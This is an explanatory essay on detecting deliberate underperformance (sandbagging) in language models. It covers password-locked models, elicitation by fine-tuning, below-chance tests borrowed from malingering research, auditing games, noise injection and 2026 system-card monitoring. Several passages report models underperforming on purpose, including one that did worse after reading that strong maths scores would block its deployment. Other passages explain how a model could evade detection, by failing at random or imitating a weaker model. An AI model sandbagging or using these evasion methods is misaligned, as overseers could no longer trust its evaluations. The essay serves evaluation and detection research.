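Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is the clearest case of teaching. The opponent in this test always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves from one demonstration game. In most cases, training on one such game raised the score to nearly 100%. So a large gain from one example isn't enough to show that the model already had the ability.

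Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much useful information a model absorbs in training. Let ℓ_i be the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, and L its final loss on new examples. The excess description length is

EDL = Σ_i (ℓ_i − L)

On a four-option test, a uniform guesser has a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits per question. Suppose training lowers this to 0.5 bits. If the first example is enough, the EDL is 1.5 bits. If the loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 750 bits. The two models could match each other's scores both before and after training, but the first probably needed only to learn which of its existing abilities to use.

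Donoway and colleagues report that training on random labels gives an EDL near zero, as it should, because nothing in those labels helps with new examples. They also describe an experiment in which models that had first been taught a skill, such as multiplication, needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn a task that used it. This is good evidence that the amount of information needed depends on what the model already knows. Models also have to learn the answer format, which can produce a quick early gain, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

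*Bits That Count*, a companion paper, finds that a few bits from a single example can draw out much of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is far too little to hold the contents of a biology course, but it could be enough for a short list of winning moves.

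### Testing on facts the training left out

For knowledge of facts, the best control is to train on some facts and test on others that can't be inferred from them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used this control on models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make them forget certain facts. For one dataset, which contained the years of historical events, they retrained the models on four-fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest.

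For facts from pretraining, the models regained at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so most of the supposedly forgotten facts must still have been in the weights.

This inference fails if retraining makes the test facts easier to guess. Deeb and Roger checked for this using invented people with random birth years. A model that had never learned any of the birth years was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on questions about the rest. Chance was 25%, and 31.2% was the best of several attempts, so retraining seems to have taught the model little or nothing about the remaining people.

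On real tests, training can also teach shortcuts, as when Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone. If fine-tuning on half our biology questions raised a model's score on the other half from 31% to 50%, the model might have learned similar shortcuts. Training a second copy with the questions hidden would show how much of the gain shortcuts could explain. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model pretrained on very little biology would also help.

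Skills are difficult to split this cleanly. Deeb and Roger point out that their method doesn't work for programming, because practising some programming tasks improves performance on others. In such cases, comparing how much training different models need may provide the best available evidence.

### Does artificial hiding resemble natural failure?

Password-locked models have learned to do the task well, along with a simple rule for when not to use that ability. A method that overrides the rule will restore the ability. A model that fails for ordinary reasons may have no such rule. For example, it may store two facts but be unable to combine them without writing out the first, and perhaps no small change to its activations would fix this.

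Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge several such differences. Their models were trained specifically to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover than one picked up incidentally. In their experiments, small models that learned to hide an ability from the start also needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later, though the total was still small. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that their locks may be easier to undo than underperformance arising from a model's own goals or reasoning.

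Le and colleagues provide some evidence that the results extend beyond passwords. They trained a model with reinforcement learning to answer incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested that it was being tested. Setting the activations to their honest values recovered 99% of the lost accuracy. However, the direction they had to edit depended on whether the model underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A tester therefore can't expect a direction found in an artificially locked model to work on one that underperforms for another reason.

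Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what has to be true for a low score after fine-tuning to be a reliable upper limit on what a model can do:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises this underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

The first condition failed for one model that Taylor and colleagues studied. The model was locked only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. The second condition can fail if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do its own way. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on one research-engineering test checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate people might make them worse. The third condition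 can fail if the model would need far more examples than the tester has.

Even for locked models, the failure rate is uncertain. If a method succeeds on all eleven models in a sample, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 74% to 100%, and the interval assumes the next model is like the first eleven.

For our biology test, a tester could get more relevant evidence by locking a copy of the model on a subject it clearly knows, such as chemistry, and then applying the same prompts, reasoning and fine-tuning to both models. If these restored the copy's chemistry score but left the original at 31% in biology, it would be much more plausible that the original doesn't know most of the answers.

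## Detecting deliberate underperformance

Developers and governments use test results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they might release a sandbagging model with too few. Fine-tuning can often restore hidden ability, but evaluators also want to know whether the model hid it on purpose, because that would be a reason to distrust its other results. One way to detect this comes from tests for people who fake memory loss.

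### The argument from feigned memory loss

In a forced-choice test, a psychologist asks questions that each have two equally plausible answers, and the person has to guess if they don't know. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, explains how this can expose someone who falsely claims to have forgotten a crime. The argument has three premises:

1. A person with no information about the right answers will score about 50%.
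2. A person who reliably scores lower must have some information about the right answers.
3. A person who has this information and still picks wrong answers is doing so on purpose.

Suppose someone gets 35 out of 100 questions right. A guesser's score has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 35 is three standard deviations below the mean. The exact probability that a guesser scores 35 or less is

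Σ_{k=0}^{35} C(100, k)/2^100 ≈ 0.002

Reversing all of this person's answers would give 65 right, so the answers contain information even though most of them are wrong. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies this method catches 40–60% of people who are feigning and clears about 95% of those who are not.

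### Where the premises can fail

The first premise requires guesses to be unrelated to the right answers. Jelicic describes a man who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and claimed to remember nothing. Before testing him, the examiners asked ten forensic psychologists to pick the more plausible answer to each of 25 questions. The examiners then dropped five questions whose two answers weren't equally plausible. If the true answers had sounded less plausible than the false ones, someone with no memory of the crime could have scored well below 50%.

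Misconceptions can also push a model's score below chance, and so can the way testers choose the questions. Claude Haiku scored 20.4% on a four-option exam after Ovcharov removed the questions it usually got right with the question text hidden. Testers should therefore check what a model scores with the questions hidden before they assume that a model that doesn't know the answers would score 25%.

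The second premise is safer. If the test-maker places the right answers at random, a model that ignores the content of the options will score at chance on average, even if it picks some letters more often than others. A model that reliably scores below chance must therefore be responding to the content. But it may do so without recognising that it has information about the right answers, for example by choosing options that repeat a popular myth.

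For language models, the third premise is the weakest. As we saw, models have scored far below chance because they swapped the meanings of two answer letters, or because they treated "Is it not correct that...?" as a request to agree. They had information about the right answers, but there was no reason to think they were trying to fail. A tester who gets a below-chance result should change the answer letters and the question wording before suspecting sandbagging.

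Deliberate underperformance may be the developer's intention rather than the model's. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) counts it as sandbagging whether the model or its developer initiated it.

Avoiding correct answers also produces a clear signal only if the model knows many of them. Suppose our biology model knows 40 of the 500 answers, avoids all of them and guesses on the other 460. It will get about 115 right, or 23%, and a uniform guesser does at least that badly about one time in six. A model that knew 400 answers and avoided them all would get only about 25 right, which is almost impossible by guessing.

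### Telling small models to do badly

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) is a preregistered test of whether below-chance scores would reveal sandbagging in language models. Three small models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and had ten options each, so chance was 10%. One instruction told the models to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. Cacioli predicted that under this instruction, accuracy would fall significantly below chance in at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject.

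None of them fell below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. The results for economics show how differently the models behaved:

| Model | Ordinary instruction | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform. Llama followed it, but by favoring certain letters rather than avoiding right answers. It chose E or F on 58% of all questions. On physics questions where E was the right answer, Llama was 33 percentage points more accurate when told to underperform than when answering normally.

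The last column shows that Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the instruction was specific enough. Each of those figures comes from only about 167 questions, so 2.4% is about four right answers. The effect was much weaker in law, where Qwen scored 12.0% and Phi 8.4%.

Cacioli's test could have missed some kinds of avoidance because a score had to be about 6% or lower to count as significantly below chance. A model that normally scores 30% would still get about 8% if it avoided the correct answer on every question it knew and guessed on the others. But the models told to underperform all scored above 15%, so a more sensitive test would have given the same result.

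Llama might have favored E and F because the wrong answers in those positions happened to be tempting. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the ten options by a random number of places, so that each position held a different option. Llama chose E on 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after, so it was favoring the position or the letter.

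With the options rotated, Llama got 72.1% of the questions right when the answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Although 4.3% is well below 10%, Llama could score that low without recognising the right answers, because it rarely chose A. A model with this habit could therefore seem to be avoiding right answers on a test that put too many of them at A.

The content still affected Llama's answers, though. If it hadn't, Llama's accuracies for the ten positions would have added up to about 100%, by the same reasoning as in Ovcharov's check. Those for E, F and G alone add up to 139%, so Llama was still more likely to choose an option when that option was correct. On individual questions, Llama gave the same letter after the rotation 37.3% of the time and followed the same content 19.7% of the time. Cacioli had decided in advance that only a same-letter rate above 50% would confirm that Llama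 was following position, and so reported this result as ambiguous.

Cacioli suggests that evaluators look for an uneven use of letters, measured by the normalised entropy

H = −Σ_j r_j log r_j / log 10

where r_j is the share of answers that are letter j. H is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. Llama's value fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was underperforming.

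This check takes little compute and requires only the model's answers. But models can favor one letter without being told to do badly, as Llama 3.1 8B did when Ovcharov hid the exam questions. Cacioli acknowledges that the false-alarm rate is unknown and that only one model showed the pattern. A more capable model that chose wrong answers by their content might not show it.

### Aiming for an ordinary score

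People who feign a disability often avoid scoring too low. In studies that Orthey and colleagues cite, about 40% of feigners picked wrong answers, while 45–50% mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing. A test for below-chance scores misses the second group.

A model that knows every answer on our biology test could hide this from any statistical test based on its total score. If it gives the right answer with a probability of 25%, deciding separately for each question, its total will follow the same binomial distribution as that of a model guessing uniformly among four options. It could also use a probability of 40% or 60% to get the total we would expect from a moderately able model.

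People leave other traces because they are bad at imitating randomness. When they try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Orthey and colleagues studied 73 students who pretended to be red–green colour-blind by mixing right and wrong answers over 100 trials. For those who took the standard test, the number of switches between right and wrong answers distinguished them from simulated guessers with an AUC of 0.69. For those who saw fainter colours on some trials, the AUC was 0.58, which could have been luck. But some of these students' accuracy varied with how faint the colours were, and a measure of this had an AUC of 0.70. A model that used a good random number generator to choose when to fail would leave neither trace.

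Evaluators could also look at which questions a model gets wrong. A weak model should do better on easy questions than on hard ones, whereas a model that deliberately fails at random will miss both equally often. Orthey and colleagues describe a study by Frederick and Foster in which people feigning a cognitive deficit scored below chance on easy items and closer to chance on harder ones. Cacioli notes that van der Weij and colleagues have proposed comparing accuracy with difficulty in language models too. This comparison would not detect a model that copied the mistakes of a weaker model.

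Capable models can stay well above chance when told to underperform. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do so on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build dangerous weapons, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. We know that 68.9% is too low only because OpenAI also tested the models without the instruction. If a model always deliberately underperformed on this test, evaluators would have no full-effort score for comparison.

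### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested several detection methods in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

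In the first phase, the blue team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. After up to 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to release.

Reading the models' answers had misled the blue team. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a smaller model, so its mistakes looked natural. Some honest models made mistakes that looked deliberate. One scored 49.9% on a hard science test, which an automated reviewer called suspicious because it was so close to 50%. Another was a small model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and treated its ordinary failures as evidence of deliberate underperformance.

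Different prompts didn't help much either. They raised the scores of some honest models more than Cedar's, and the team never found a reliable way to tell whether a gain meant that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

The probes did better. The team had trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks and fell when the researchers later supplied the password. The team didn't trust this result enough to act on it, partly because harmless habits of phrasing also set off the probes in an honest model. The probes failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the researchers had unlocked it.

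In the second phase, the team could fine-tune the models. Cedar improved greatly after training on a single example, which exposed it, and the absence of such gains helped to clear one honest model. But the team had no time to train Oak on the hacking challenges and became less suspicious of it, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that this training would probably have exposed Oak.

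Five models are too few to estimate how often any of these methods works. The blue team may have overstated its confidence, because it got credit for catching a sandbagging model only if it gave that model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging. The red team directly trained its models to underperform, which may make them harder to detect than models that have to reason about when to fail. Still, the game shows that a careful team can mistake honest models for sandbagging ones and vice versa.

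### Adding noise to the weights

Random damage to a model should usually make it worse. If the model is sandbagging, though, the damage may disrupt whatever makes it underperform before it destroys the ability itself. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding small random numbers to a model's weights at about 100 levels of noise, with five different sets of random numbers. They then calculated the improvement ratio

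φ = m/b

where b is the model's accuracy without noise and m is its best accuracy with noise.

The ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models that were trying to answer correctly, and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models that the researchers had prompted or trained to underperform. A classifier using only the ratio distinguished the two groups with 96.2% accuracy on models left out of its training.

The ratio can exceed 1 through luck, because m is the best of about 500 scores. On multiple-choice tests, it can also rise even if the noise reveals no hidden ability. The model with a ratio of 10.3 must have scored at most 9.7% without noise, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and that is far below the 25% expected from guessing on this science test. Noise that only made such a model guess at random would raise its score to about 25% and give it a high ratio. Tice and colleagues had told their models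 to answer incorrectly, which may be why some scored below chance when Cacioli's did not.

This objection doesn't apply to mathematics problems without answer options, where random answers would almost always be wrong. The ratios for underperforming models on these problems ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. In the most realistic case, the researchers told Mistral Large to do its best, but a file it read contained a note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved about 67% of the 30 problems. Two noisy versions of the model solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the consequences of doing well.

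Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they added noise to the models from their game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed with the reported spread, the AUC is only about 0.66. Even if trained underperformance is harder to disrupt than prompted underperformance, that alone can't explain the difference, because the two password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested were also trained to underperform and had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0.

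### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that 1% of models sandbag, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm for 5% of honest models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 sandbag and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The probability that a flagged model is really sandbagging is therefore

90/(90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of deliberate underperformance from 1% to 15%, which may justify more tests. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise to 77%, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. They may not be, since in the auditing game the same odd habits misled both the probes and the people reading the answers.

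Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few sandbagging models. If the detector caught every sandbagging model but still flagged 5% of honest ones, 17% of its alarms would be right. If it still caught 90% but flagged only 1% of honest models, 48% would be right.

Experiments can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice because they include so many sandbagging models. Two of the five models in the auditing game were sandbagging, and at that rate 92% of our detector's alarms would be correct. Psychologists who test disability claimants may also face a high base rate. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of claimants had abnormal scores on tests of effort. Nobody knows the true rate for language models, and the 1% used here is only an illustration.

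Jelicic makes this kind of mistake about the man who claimed to have forgotten the stabbing. The man got 14 of the 20 questions wrong, and a guesser would do at least that badly 5.8% of the time. Jelicic infers that there was less than a 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. But suppose that half of people who feign amnesia would score that low. Then if we gave the man a 50% chance of having genuine amnesia before the test, we should lower it to 10% afterward, and if we started at 90%, we should lower it only to 51%. Jelicic did have other evidence against him, including a high score on a questionnaire that lists implausible symptoms.

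### What the 2026 system cards test

AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model. In these tests, a model sometimes underperforms openly, for example by refusing to answer a question about biological weapons. To account for this, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a right answer. On one set of 60 biology questions, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the experts' 80%. The adjusted score is an upper limit on what Astra would have scored without refusing, since it might not have known all the answers it refused to give. It doesn't correct for wrong answers given on purpose.

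Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (2026), for covert underperformance, or sandbagging, by having another model read transcripts of its tests. According to a summary called *Sandbagging*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. Of these, 597 were from biological tasks run on a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing, because refusals are more common on those tasks. In a later system card, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging.

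A clean result like this should reassure us more if the monitoring would catch most real cases. If 1% of models sandbag and a monitor with 5% false alarms catches 90% of them, a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of sandbagging. If the monitor catches only 10%, the chance is still about 0.95%. The auditing game gives some reason for doubt, since people and automated tools read Cedar's answers closely and found nothing suspicious.

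OpenAI tested its monitors by telling GPT-6 Astra to sandbag. The monitors missed most cases when the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. The test shows what Astra can do when instructed, but not how likely it is to sandbag without being told to.

The same system card includes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Apollo said this was partly why the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.
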